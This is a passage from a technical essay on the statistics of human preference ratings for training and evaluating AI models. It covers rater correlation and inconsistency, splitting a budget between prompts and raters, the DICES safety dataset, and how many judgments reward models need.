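*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analyzes 1,340 chatbot conversations, each rated safe, unsafe or unsure by 60 to 104 people. Its simplest model places the ratings on a hidden continuous scale and gives every rater and every conversation an adjustment. The paper prints the spread of these adjustments but not the shares of variation. If the printed spreads are exponentials, as the table's caption suggests, lasting differences between raters account for about 28% of the variation on the hidden scale, and differences between conversations for about 32%. Their 60% total is close to the 59% that the paper reports for the model's fit, so this reading is probably right. The design effect depends on the correlation between the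 same rater's recorded answers, which is lower than 28%. For "safe" against the other two options, it is roughly 0.17. With that correlation, 40 raters can never provide more information than about 235 people who each rate one conversation, however many conversations the 40 rate. The paper advises anyone short of money to give each rater fewer items and recruit more raters per item.

Choices between two answers probably have a lower correlation than this, because part of what separates raters is strictness. A strict rater marks down everything, but when two answers compete, the strictness applies to both and cancels out. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, collected 1,053 ratings of 200 film-recommendation dialogues on 18 qualities, such as accuracy and rapport. For 17 of the 18, agreement on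 the exact scores was zero by their measure, because some raters were consistently harsher than others. Once they allowed for each rater's baseline, a common signal appeared, and raters also agreed to some extent on which dialogues were better. (They too report an "intraclass correlation", but theirs is the share of variation that comes from the dialogues. A high value is good news there and bad news here.)

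Raters differ in taste as well as strictness, and a preference for short, warm or cautious answers still affects pairwise choices. Some of this may depend on who the raters are, but measured traits explain little of it. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in the ratings, or 6.9% with interactions between traits. Differences between raters must account for more than this, because people with identical traits also differ. Even with r = 0.023, 150 ratings per person would have a design effect of 4.4.

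A developer who records which rater made each judgment can estimate r from the spread of the raters' averages. If each rater made 1,000 judgments and all had the same underlying rate of 50%, chance alone would give their averages a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. A standard deviation of 11 points would imply that r is about 0.05. This method works only if raters receive prompts at random, so it can't be used on data like Anthropic's, where raters wrote their own prompts.

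### Raters who disagree with themselves

The rest of the variation lies within raters, and some of it is inconsistency. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked in PRISM for cases in which one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. The median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their similar pairs.

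The pooled rate is lower than that median, with 136 of all 683 similar pairs (19.9%) inconsistent. The median counts every rater equally, including those with perhaps one or two similar pairs, while the pooled rate gives more weight to raters with many pairs, who were evidently more consistent. In PluriHarms, where nearly everyone rated the same seven similar pairs, the two figures are almost the same, at 36.7% and 35.7%.

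Some of the conflicts are hard to explain. One PRISM rater scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" on three occasions, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases of conflicting scores for identical exchanges and judged that in 25 of them the rater had no real preference to report. But they selected those cases because the scores conflicted, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common inconsistency is. Scores may also exaggerate the problem for preference data, since a shift of 15 points changes a rater's choice only when the two answers have similar scores. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that people rating translations were more consistent with their own earlier judgments, on average, when choosing between two translations than when scoring them on a five-point scale, although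 they agreed with one another less.

Asking the same rater the same question twice helps with some of this. In a hypothetical population, 60% of people lean towards the first answer of a pair, 40% lean towards the second, and everyone picks against their leaning 10% of the time. The first answer then receives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of the judgments.

| Design | Judgments | Standard error (points) |
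|---|---|---|
| 100 people, asked once | 100 | 4.9 |
| 100 people, asked twice | 200 | 4.5 |
| 100 people, asked without limit | – | 3.9 |
| 200 people, asked once | 200 | 3.5 |

For a total of 200 judgments, adding 100 new raters gives a better estimate than asking the first 100 twice, and asking the first 100 more times never makes up the difference. However, repeated questions let the developer measure and correct for slips, which adding raters can't do. Slips pull the result from 60% towards an even split, and because new raters slip too, a larger pool settles on 58%. Two answers from the same person will differ 18% of the time, which implies a slip rate of 10%, and the developer can then recover the true split as (0.58 − 0.10)/0.80 = 60%. A modest set of repeated questions is enough for this.

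The correction assumes that slips are independent and equally likely in both directions. If raters favor whichever answer appears first, repeating the question with the answers in the same order reproduces the error. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average. Part of that gap could come from the scale, because someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts, but it also removed many of the more permissive people, so the new verdicts aren't necessarily closer to what the population thinks.

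The limit on what repeated ratings can add also applies to AI judges. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten repeat ratings by one model typically carried about as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

### Shared working conditions

All of this assumes that different raters are independent, which they may not be. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) that when raters work for the same vendor, on the same schedule and with the same distressing material, their judgments may shift in the same direction. For example, if they are all tired or upset, they might start to favor answers that offer immediate comfort.

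The design effect then applies to judgments grouped by workplace rather than by person. In one illustration, 1,000 workers in five workplaces of 200 make one judgment each, and judgments from the same workplace have a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the 1,000 workers are worth about 48 independent ones. Hiring more people into the same five workplaces could never raise that number above 5/0.1 = 50.

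Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also distinguish this loss of precision from a lasting shift. If strain affects 20% of judgments and makes a certain kind of answer 15 points more popular in them, that answer's average popularity rises by 3 points, whether or not the raters' errors are correlated. Collecting more judgments under the same conditions doesn't remove the shift.

They present this as a hypothesis, noting that nobody has directly measured the correlation among people who rate answers for preference training and that most of the evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation. The correlation would also be hard to detect from the dataset alone. A developer who hires everyone through one vendor has a single cluster and no second workforce to compare it with, and raters whose judgments have all shifted the same way will still agree with one another.

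## Dividing a budget between prompts and raters

The design effect for repeated raters assumes that every judgment uses a new, randomly drawn prompt. If several people judge the same prompt, the choice of prompts becomes another source of error, and a developer with a fixed number of judgments has to decide how many prompts to spread them over. The right number depends on whether the developer wants to estimate an average over prompts or the preference share on a particular pair.

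### The variance of an average over prompts

Suppose again that a developer wants to know how often people choose the shorter of two answers. The developer draws k prompts at random from the model's traffic, each with one pair of answers, and n randomly drawn raters each judge all k of them. Statisticians call this a balanced crossed design. The variance of a single record is still p(1 − p), but it now has three parts:

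- a is the variance of the raters' personal rates.
- b is the variance of the preference shares across prompts. It is large if the shorter answer wins easily on some prompts and loses badly on others.
- c is everything else, including slips and one rater's unusual reaction to one prompt.

Averaging over n raters divides a by n, and averaging over k prompts divides b by k. The leftover part differs from one judgment to the next, so averaging divides it by the total number of judgments:

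variance of the average = a/n + b/k + c/(nk)

Suppose p is 50%, so the three parts add up to 0.25. Let a be 0.0125, which matches the intraclass correlation of 0.05 used before, and let b be 0.05, which means that preference shares have a standard deviation of about 22 points across prompts. That leaves 0.1875 for c. If 100 raters each judge the same 100 prompts, the variance is 0.000125 + 0.0005 + 0.00001875, or about 0.00064, and the standard error is about 2.5 points. The 10,000 judgments are only as precise as about 388 judgments, each by a different person on a different prompt. Most of the variance comes from having only 100 prompts, and adding raters can't reduce that part.

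Real tables of raters and prompts have gaps. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, derives a version of the formula that allows for them, using the ratings of films by customers of Netflix as an example. If every rater does the same amount of work and every prompt receives the same number of judgments, it becomes

variance of the average = a/(number of raters) + b/(number of prompts) + c/(number of judgments)

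If the counts are unequal, effective numbers replace the numbers of raters and prompts, as they did for raters with unequal workloads. The Netflix dataset has over 100 million ratings, but they are concentrated on popular films, so the film behind a randomly chosen rating has about 56,200 ratings on average. Dividing 100 million by 56,200 gives an effective number of about 1,800 films. Treating the ratings as independent would understate the films' contribution to the variance by a factor of about 56,200.

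### Why breadth is better for an average

If the numbers of raters and judgments are fixed, adding prompts changes only the middle term of the formula. That term is smallest when every judgment has its own prompt. The table uses the illustrative variances and 10,000 judgments throughout.

| Raters | Prompts | Judgments per prompt | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 2.5 |
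| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

Having 100 raters cover 10,000 prompts gives a better estimate than having 10,000 raters all judge the same 100 prompts. But with only 100 raters, cutting judgments per prompt from ten to one to cover more prompts helps little, because most of the error comes from differences between raters.

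Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, use a restaurant to explain breadth and depth. A thousand people could each try one meal, or 20 people could each try the same 50 meals, for a total of 1,000 meals either way. If we apply the illustrative variances to the share of meals that diners like, the standard error is 1.6 points for the first plan and 4.3 for the second. The second plan's error is larger because it has both fewer dishes and fewer diners, which a developer can change separately.

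The size of b decides how much breadth is worth, and a developer can't estimate it from a dataset with one judgment per prompt. Two judgments by different people on a sample of prompts are enough. If the overall rate is p, then

b = p(1 − p) − (disagreement rate)/2

If the overall rate is 50% and raters disagree on 40% of prompts, b is 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05. InstructGPT's raters disagreed about 27% of the time, which would make b 0.115 if the overall rate was 50%. OpenAI screened its raters for agreement, so b would probably be lower for a random sample of people.

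Prompts also cost money, which can justify some repetition. If each judgment comes from a new rater, the best number of judgments per prompt is

√[(a + c)/b × (cost of a prompt)/(cost of a judgment)]

or one, if the formula gives less than one. In the illustration, (a + c)/b is 4. If preparing a prompt and its two answers costs as much as one judgment, the developer should collect two judgments on each prompt. If an expert has to write the prompt and this costs as much as 25 judgments, the best number is ten. Developers who take prompts from usage logs and generate the answers automatically pay little for each extra prompt, so one judgment is usually the right number for them.

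The prompt term disappears if a developer cares only about 100 particular prompts, such as a list of questions that a regulator has asked about, and includes them all. Only the raters and the leftover part then contribute error.

Spreading labels over more items also helps a developer choose between two models. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, consider how to pick the better of two binary classifiers, which sort items into two categories. The correct label for an item is the one that most of the population of labelers would give. A tester with a fixed budget can buy one label for each of many items, or buy several labels for each of fewer items and take the majority vote. They prove that for a large enough budget, one label per item gives the best chance of picking the better classifier. The result also applies to reward models if the developer scores them by how often they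 pick the answer that most people prefer.

If 60% of people would give the correct label, a majority of three gives it 64.8% of the time, as in the earlier arithmetic for small panels. The expected gap between the classifiers' measured accuracies is the true gap multiplied by 2p − 1, where p is the label's accuracy, so using three votes increases it from 0.20 to 0.296 of the true gap, or by 48%. But with a fixed budget, three votes per item leave a third as many items, and the gap would have to grow by a factor of √3, or about 73%, to compensate. Dorner and Hardt show that with three votes it never grows by more than 50%.

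The proof covers only large budgets, but a numerical search over more than four billion settings supported the same conclusion for small ones. The conclusion can fail when items are expensive, or when labelers' mistakes systematically favor the worse classifier. The proof also assumes that each label comes from an independently drawn labeler, so the rater term in the crossed formula does not apply.

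### Why a particular pair needs depth

With 10,000 judgments by different people on different prompts, the developer in the illustration can estimate the average to within about one percentage point. But the developer has only one person's choice on the reply to the grieving friend, so the estimated preference share for that pair is either 0% or 100%. Estimating it to within 5 points takes 385 people who all judge that pair. The budget of 10,000 judgments would cover only 25 pairs at 385 judgments per pair.

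The first few extra judgments on a pair are the most informative. For an even split, the standard error falls from 50 points with one judgment to 35 with two and 29 with three. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) reports a similar pattern in three datasets of dialogues labeled for emotion. In one of them, IEMOCAP, the first additional vote on an item reduced prediction error by 0.583 on a logarithmic scale, and the second by 0.221. When the aim was broad coverage, spreading a fixed budget across items beat concentrating it on fewer items at all 15 budget settings tested, and the advantage was statistically significant at 14 of them. The paper presents this finding as specific to its datasets.

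### Rare topics

A dataset can give an accurate average and still barely cover some topics. Suppose questions about organ donation make up 0.1% of a model's traffic. It takes about 3,000 random prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least one such question, because the probability that N prompts include none is 0.999^N, which first falls below 5% at N = 2,995.

| Share of traffic | Random prompts for a 95% chance of one example | Random prompts for 385 examples on average |
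|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 38,500 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 385,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 3.85 million |

A developer can learn almost nothing from one example about what people prefer on organ donation. Estimating the average share for the topic to within 5 points takes 385 judgments, each by a different person on a different prompt. If raters judge each prompt once, the developer needs 385,000 random prompts on average to collect that many, and about 420,000 for a 95% chance of doing so. Judging each prompt ten times would produce 385 judgments on the topic from only 38,500 prompts, but they would cover about 39 distinct questions, so the estimate would be less accurate.

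If prompts were a random sample of traffic, a dataset the size of Anthropic's, with 169,352 judgments, would contain about 169 on a topic that makes up 0.1% of traffic. One the size of PRISM, with 27,172, would contain about 27. If raters were evenly divided on the topic, the margins of error would be about 8 and 19 percentage points, even if each judgment came from a different person.

Traffic usually includes many rare topics. If it consisted of 1,000 topics with equal shares, 3,000 random prompts would miss about 50 of them, and a 95% chance of covering every topic would take about 9,900 prompts. Measuring what a small group of raters prefers on a rare topic takes far more data. If the group makes up 1% of raters and the topic makes up 0.1% of prompts, only one random judgment in 100,000 is relevant, so collecting 385 relevant judgments would take about 38.5 million in total.

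All these figures are for a developer who draws prompts without regard to topic. A developer who can recognize questions about organ donation in the logs can draw 385 of them directly.

### A million separate pairs

Suppose a developer wants to estimate the preference share on each of a million pairs, not just the average, with 95% confidence that every estimate is within 5 percentage points of the truth.

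Polling 385 people on each pair isn't enough, because that number gives 95% confidence for only one pair at a time. As in the comparison of many policies, the developer can divide the 5% risk equally, here among the million pairs. Statisticians call this a union bound, because the probability that at least one estimate fails can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

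n = ln(2 × 1,000,000 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) = 17.504 / 0.005 ≈ 3,501

A single pair would need 738 judgments by the same inequality, so guaranteeing a million estimates at once raises the number of judgments per pair by a factor of less than five. The total reaches 3.5 billion mainly because there are a million pairs. At one minute each, the judgments would take about 58 million hours.

Each pair needs 3,501 independently drawn people, but the same people can judge several pairs, so a million pairs don't require 3.5 billion people. The union bound holds even if the errors on different pairs are correlated. In principle, 3,501 people could judge all million pairs, though at a minute per judgment each would need about eight years of full-time work. A more realistic plan might use 3.5 million people who judge 1,000 pairs each.

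Unlike an average over pairs, the share on any one pair loses no precision when raters are reused, since nobody judges the same pair twice. But if a small pool happens to contain too many people who like short answers, the estimates will be off in the same direction on many pairs. The bound limits the error on each pair, but averaging over the pairs won't cancel the error they share.

Even a million pairs are few compared with the prompts a widely used model receives, so developers can't estimate preferences separately for everything users might ask. They rely on the reward model to generalize to the rest.

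### DICES, a dataset with unusual depth

DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) is one of the few public datasets with enough ratings per item to show what additional ratings contribute. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. They note that most annotation tasks use only three to five raters per conversation.

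DICES has two parts. In the larger one, 173 people in India and the United States rated 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings for each. In the other, a fully crossed design, 123 people in the United States each rated all 350 conversations. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers in 12 groups, one for each combination of three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups. They later removed 19 people for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The youngest age group made up 49 of the remaining 104, so the final pool wasn't balanced by age.

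The raters answered 16 questions about possible harms, bias, misinformation and other problems in each conversation. If a rater answered "yes" to any of them, that rater's rating of the conversation counted as unsafe. About 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% were unsafe and 6% were unsure.

With 104 raters, the margin of error for a single conversation is at most about 10 percentage points. One of the dataset's main findings is that the raters' majority disagreed with a safety expert's label on 34% of the 350 conversations. In most of these cases, the expert considered the conversation unsafe and the majority considered it safe. Sampling chance could have produced many such disagreements with three raters per conversation, but with 104 it can explain only those where the vote was close. The raters could still differ from the wider public.

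For an average over conversations, the same 36,400 ratings are much less impressive. On the rough reading of *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* used earlier, lasting differences between raters account for about 17% of the variance in whether a rating is "safe". The same conversion gives about 20% for differences between conversations. With 60% of ratings safe, the total variance is 0.24, so a is 0.041, b is 0.048 and c is 0.151. The crossed formula then gives

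0.041/104 + 0.048/350 + 0.151/36,400 ≈ 0.00053

The standard error is 2.3 points, about the same as if 450 people had each rated a different conversation. About three quarters of the variance comes from having only 104 raters. This would be an expensive way to estimate an average, but it isn't a flaw in a dataset built to compare groups of people on the same conversations.

### How many ratings per item it takes to compare models

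Aroyo and colleagues left open how many raters each conversation needs. Several later papers have tried to answer this with simulations that estimate how many human ratings a tester needs to show that one model matches people's responses better than another.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, fitted simulated ratings to seven real datasets and found that five to ten responses per item were not enough for many common measures. When they measured how far a model's average rating lay from the human average, they needed at least 25 raters per item, even with 1,000 items. With a fixed budget, collecting up to 100 responses per item could make the comparison more reliable.

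*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) extended the simulator to responses that fall into categories, such as "toxic" and "not toxic". For each simulated item, the simulator draws a set of category probabilities from a distribution fitted to a real dataset. The human raters and model A both respond according to these probabilities, so model A is as good as a second group of people. Model B responds according to a mixture of the same probabilities and random noise. The simulator repeats this 1,000 times and calculates the p-value, which is how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one between A and B. Testers normally want the p-value to be no more than 5%.

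The researchers tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 raters per item. They used DICES and four other sources of ratings: social media comments rated for toxicity, items rated for offensiveness by people in 21 countries (D3code), and two questions about tweets on jobs. The table gives the smallest budget that distinguished the models when 30% of model B's mixture was noise, and the number of raters per item that worked best at that budget. "Accuracy" is how often a model's most common response matches the raters' most common response. "Total variation" adds up the differences between the model's and the raters' shares for each category.

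| Dataset | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Jobs, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Jobs, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For every dataset, a budget of 1,000 or less was enough on at least one measure. For accuracy, one or two raters per item worked best on four of the five datasets, which fits Dorner and Hardt's theorem. The exception was the third jobs question, which has 12 categories, and the theorem covers only two. Total variation required far more raters per item.

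Depth, the number of responses per item, matters for total variation because chance differences between two small groups don't cancel out when averaged across items. Suppose people and model A are evenly split on every item, while model B is split 60–40, so its share is off by 10 points. With ten responses per item from the raters and from each model, A's share differs from the raters' by about 18 points on average by chance. B's differs by less than 2 points more, so its real error barely shows. With 100 responses, A's average difference is about 6 points and B's is about 5 points more than that. Adding items makes these averages more precise but doesn't remove the chance differences from them.

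The best designs for total variation also contain very few items. For DICES, 500 ratings with 80 raters per item cover about six conversations, and the design for the third jobs question uses only one tweet. So few items are enough in the simulator because it mixes the same proportion of noise into model B's responses on every item. A real model might be worse than its rival on medical questions and better on recipes, and you couldn't detect that from six conversations. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't explore other kinds of noise or test their recommendations on newly collected data. In their simulations, each model also responds to an item as many times as the raters do, so part of the benefit of more raters per item comes from having more model responses.

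These simulations treat the responses to each item as if they came from new people. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption by resampling real ratings and tracking who gave them. It compares two sampling methods on DICES. One draws a set of raters and uses all their ratings on the chosen conversations. The other draws raters separately for each conversation, so a person's ratings are no longer linked across conversations.

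Tracking raters weakened the evidence, as the design effect would predict. With a budget of 5,000, the p-value for accuracy rose from 0.019 to 0.045. With a budget of 1,000, the best number of raters per conversation rose from 40 to 100 for the mean absolute error between the models' and the raters' category shares. On the toxicity data, where the same people rated comments in batches of 20, tracking the batches raised the budget needed for accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

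When every rater judges every conversation, going from 40 to 100 raters per conversation also adds 60 people to the pool. Those people would help even if they judged other conversations, an option the simulation didn't include for DICES, so the move from 40 to 100 isn't clear evidence for depth itself. The simulation also tried no more than 100 raters per conversation, so the best number could be higher.

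The follow-up also weakens the rule that accuracy favors one rater per item. The rule held for the toxicity data, but on DICES the best number of raters per item was 40 with either method. The two simulations create model B's errors differently, which may explain part of the change. Pandita and Homan's July 2026 research plan, *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation*, still listed collecting new data to check the simulator's recommendations as future work.

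### Comparing models and training them

*Forest vs Tree* and its follow-up are about comparing finished models, so neither shows how to divide a budget for training data. A test needs enough raters per prompt to measure how far each model is from people's responses. In training, a judgment on one prompt can also improve the model's answers to similar prompts, so using more prompts has an advantage that these simulations don't measure.

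Experiments on training have produced mixed results. Dorner and Hardt cite a 2008 study by Sheng and colleagues in which some decision trees, a simple kind of classifier, learned more from many labels per item than from single labels on more items when the labels were very noisy. In 2021, Chen and colleagues found that single labels on more items worked better for fine-tuning language models with realistic amounts of noise. Lin and colleagues found in 2014 that the value of relabeling depends on the subject matter and the learning algorithm's settings. The 2021 result is the closest to preference training and favors using one rater per prompt, as Anthropic's dataset and PRISM do. But in such experiments each item has a correct label and disagreement counts as noise, so the result may not apply to preference data.

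## What a reward model infers about prompts nobody rated

Estimating the preference share on each of a million pairs takes 3.5 billion judgments if a judgment on one pair provides no information about any other. A reward model scores every answer with the same formula, so a judgment about a recipe can also change its prediction for a cover letter. The number of judgments it needs grows with the complexity of the formula and doesn't depend on the number of prompts.

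### One formula for every prompt

The simplest reward model to analyze is linear. A language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of d numbers, called features, and the score is a weighted sum of them:

r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_dφ_d

Here φ₁ to φ_d are the features and w₁ to w_d are the weights learned in training. Since the Bradley-Terry formula uses only score differences, Liu and colleagues describe fitting the weights as a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. Logistic regression is a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome.

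Suppose a reward model uses only two features, brevity and warmth. On recipe pairs where the first answer is one unit shorter and equally warm, 70% of people choose it, so the weight on brevity is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. On complaint letters where the first answer is one unit warmer and equally long, 60% choose it, so the weight on warmth is 0.41. In a pair about a school report that nobody has rated, the first answer is one unit shorter but one unit less warm. It scores 0.85 − 0.41 = 0.44 higher than the second, so the model predicts that 61% of people would choose it.

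Real feature lists are much longer. Liu and colleagues give 768 features for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. These features are internal numbers that the language model already computes when it predicts text, and nobody designed them to stand for brevity or warmth.

### How many judgments the weights need

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give a bound for this linear model. After n judgments, with probability at least 1 − δ,

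error ≤ C × √[(d + ln(1/δ)) / n]

where C is a constant. The error is the typical gap (the root mean square) between the fitted lead and the true lead, taken over the pairs that raters judged.

The bound requires the true score to be a linear function of features that the developer knows in advance and keeps fixed. The features and weights must also be bounded, and every rater's judgments must independently follow the Bradley-Terry formula with the same weights. In practice, developers usually retrain the whole network, which changes the features too. Zhu and colleagues fix them to simplify the analysis. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) starts from a similar linear model and extends its setup to other reward models of limited complexity.

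For a numerical reading, the large-sample theory of logistic regression is more convenient than a bound with an unspecified constant. If people are evenly divided on most pairs, the typical error in the predicted share is about

√(0.25 × d/n)

This is the polling formula with n/d in place of n. A hundred judgments per weight give a typical error of 5 points, the same as the standard error from polling 100 people about one evenly split pair. The last column of the table uses the size of Anthropic's 2022 dataset.

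| Features | Language model | Judgments for a typical error of 5 points | Typical error with 169,352 judgments (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | GPT-2 (small) | 76,800 | 3.4 |
| 4,096 | LLaMA 7B | 409,600 | 7.8 |
| 12,288 | GPT-3 | 1,228,800 | 13.5 |

Polling 100 people about each of a million pairs would take 100 million judgments. The model with 4,096 features needs about 410,000, and it would need no more for a billion pairs. If people's weights differ, however, these figures are too optimistic, because reusing a small pool of raters adds an error that the formula leaves out.

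A developer who only wants to know which answer is ahead can tolerate some error in the estimated lead. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, identify two things that determine how quickly a model learns the order. One is the margin, the size of the true lead. As *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) also explains, an estimation error reverses the order of a pair only if it exceeds the margin. A 60–40 split is a lead of 0.41 and a 52–48 split is a lead of 0.08, so getting the closer pair right takes about 26 times as many judgments.

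Connectivity is how well the comparisons link different answers. If raters compare short answers only with short ones and long answers only with long ones, their judgments can't show how much length matters.

Lopsided pairs are also less useful here than in a poll. Liu and colleagues show that the information in one judgment is proportional to p(1 − p), so a pair that splits people 90–10 gives 36% as much information about the weights as an evenly split pair with the same difference in features. The weights depend on the lead rather than the share, and the lead changes quickly as the share approaches 0% or 100%.

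### One label or ten per pair

The error formula counts judgments regardless of how many pairs they cover, because it describes the error on pairs that people have already judged. Coverage matters more for new pairs. In ordinary linear regression with normally distributed features, the squared error on new cases is proportional to d/(k − d − 1), where d is the number of features and k is the number of distinct cases in the training data.

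Suppose a model has 4,096 features and the developer can collect 50,000 judgments. With one judgment on each of 50,000 pairs, the regression formula gives a typical error of about 14 points on the judged pairs and 15 on new ones. With ten judgments on each of 5,000 pairs, the error is still 14 points on the judged pairs but 34 on new ones, because 5,000 pairs are barely enough to determine 4,096 weights, however accurately the developer knows the share on each pair.

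Li, Li and colleagues (2025) compared these two designs in *Judging with Confidence*. They trained autoraters, language models that judge other models' answers, to state the probability that a random member of a population would prefer the second of two answers. With 5,000 pairs that had ten labels each, the autorater learned to imitate the observed shares. With 50,000 pairs that had one label each, it learned by reinforcement.

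One of the rewards Li and colleagues used penalized the squared distance between the autorater's stated probability and the label. This reward doesn't push the autorater towards extreme predictions, even though each label is either 0 or 1. If 70% of people prefer the second answer, the average penalty is 0.30 for stating 100% and 0.21 for stating 70%, which is the lowest possible average. Their other reward used logarithms and penalized confident mistakes more heavily.

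They tested the autoraters on 1,000 other pairs with ten labels each. The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted shares for two small language models, where lower is better.

| Training data | Method | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 pairs, ten labels each | Imitation | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| 5,000 pairs, ten labels each | Imitation with written reasoning | 0.103 | 0.103 |
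| 50,000 pairs, one label each | Squared-error reward | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| 50,000 pairs, one label each | Logarithmic reward | 0.093 | 0.119 |

Up to 0.025 of each figure is noise in the test labels. Li and colleagues conclude that models trained on one label per pair did consistently better, but Qwen with the logarithmic reward did worse than both models trained on ten labels per pair. The main comparison also changes both the training method and the data. In a follow-up, they trained Qwen with the squared-error reward on the ten-label data, and it still did worse than Qwen trained with the same reward on the larger set of single labels. This is better evidence that the variety of pairs matters.

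Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, produced the training labels by judging each pair as a randomly chosen persona, such as a safety advocate or a champion of concision. The experiment therefore shows how well breadth works when disagreement comes from a few scripted roles. Li and colleagues also tested the autoraters on 1,000 pairs that three people had each judged. With the squared-error reward, Gemma matched the human majority on 73.2% of them, compared with 72.5% for the better of its two ten-label versions. Qwen's figures were 73.0% and 71.9%. Each percentage has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

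### What more judgments leave in place

All of the sample sizes above depend on the assumption that some set of weights reproduces the true preference shares. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if none does, training converges to the closest available fit, with each pair counted in proportion to how often raters compared it.

In the earlier illustrative population, the share who prefer the shorter answer is 45% for the reply to a grieving friend, 67% for the recipe and 47% for the job application. A reward model whose only feature is which answer is shorter has to predict the same share for all three prompts. With judgments in proportion to traffic, it predicts the traffic-weighted average, 56.6%, which is 11.6 points too high for the grieving friend. Ten million more judgments in the same proportions would not reduce that error. If 80% of the judgments were about recipes and 10% about each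 of the other two prompts, the model would predict 62.8%, and the error for the grieving friend would grow to 17.8 points.

Giving the model a separate weight for each kind of prompt removes this error but increases the variance, because each weight is estimated from fewer judgments. In this example, the simpler model is more accurate on average with fewer than about 45 judgments in total, and the model with separate weights is more accurate with more. The same trade-off explains why developers use models with thousands of features, even though these seem to need too many judgments going by the table of sample sizes.

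Extra weights don't help with prompts that are missing from the data. If nobody rates condolences, the one-feature model predicts 59.5% for the grieving friend based on the other two prompts, while a separate weight for condolences would have no data to fit it. Zhu and colleagues' bound doesn't reflect this problem because it measures error on the judged pairs. If a feature never differs between the two answers in any of those pairs, it adds nothing to the error, however wrong its weight is.

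Tuning the language model makes poor coverage more dangerous because tuning favors whatever scores highest. Suppose raters compare answers A and B 99,999 times, and C with A once. If that one rater prefers C, the best fit puts C as far ahead of A as the limits on the weights allow, even if most people dislike C. More judgments on A and B can't correct this. Zhu and colleagues prove that in some problems, choosing the highest-scoring answer loses at least 0.1 in expected reward for every sample size above one. A "pessimistic" method that marks down poorly represented answers does better, and under their coverage assumption its loss shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). They suggest that the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model can serve a similar purpose.

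### Win rates and strength of preference

Disagreement between raters also breaks the assumption of one shared set of weights. Even if every rater follows the Bradley-Terry formula, their pooled choices generally don't. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of people. One type scores three answers 1, 2 and 3, and the other scores them 1, 2 and 4. Based on how often the pool prefers the second answer to the first and the third to the second, the formula predicts that 91.9% would prefer the third to the first. The actual figure is 91.7%. The mismatch is tiny, but it means no single set of scores can reproduce all the shares.

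With unlimited data, the scores rank the answers to a prompt by *Borda count*, the probability that a random rater prefers an answer to a random alternative from the dataset. Shirali and colleagues adapt a result by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell to show this for DPO, and the same reasoning applies to reward models. At the best fit, the model's predicted win rate for each answer, averaged over the alternatives, equals the answer's Borda count. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted win rate, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. This holds if the model is flexible enough to score each answer separately.

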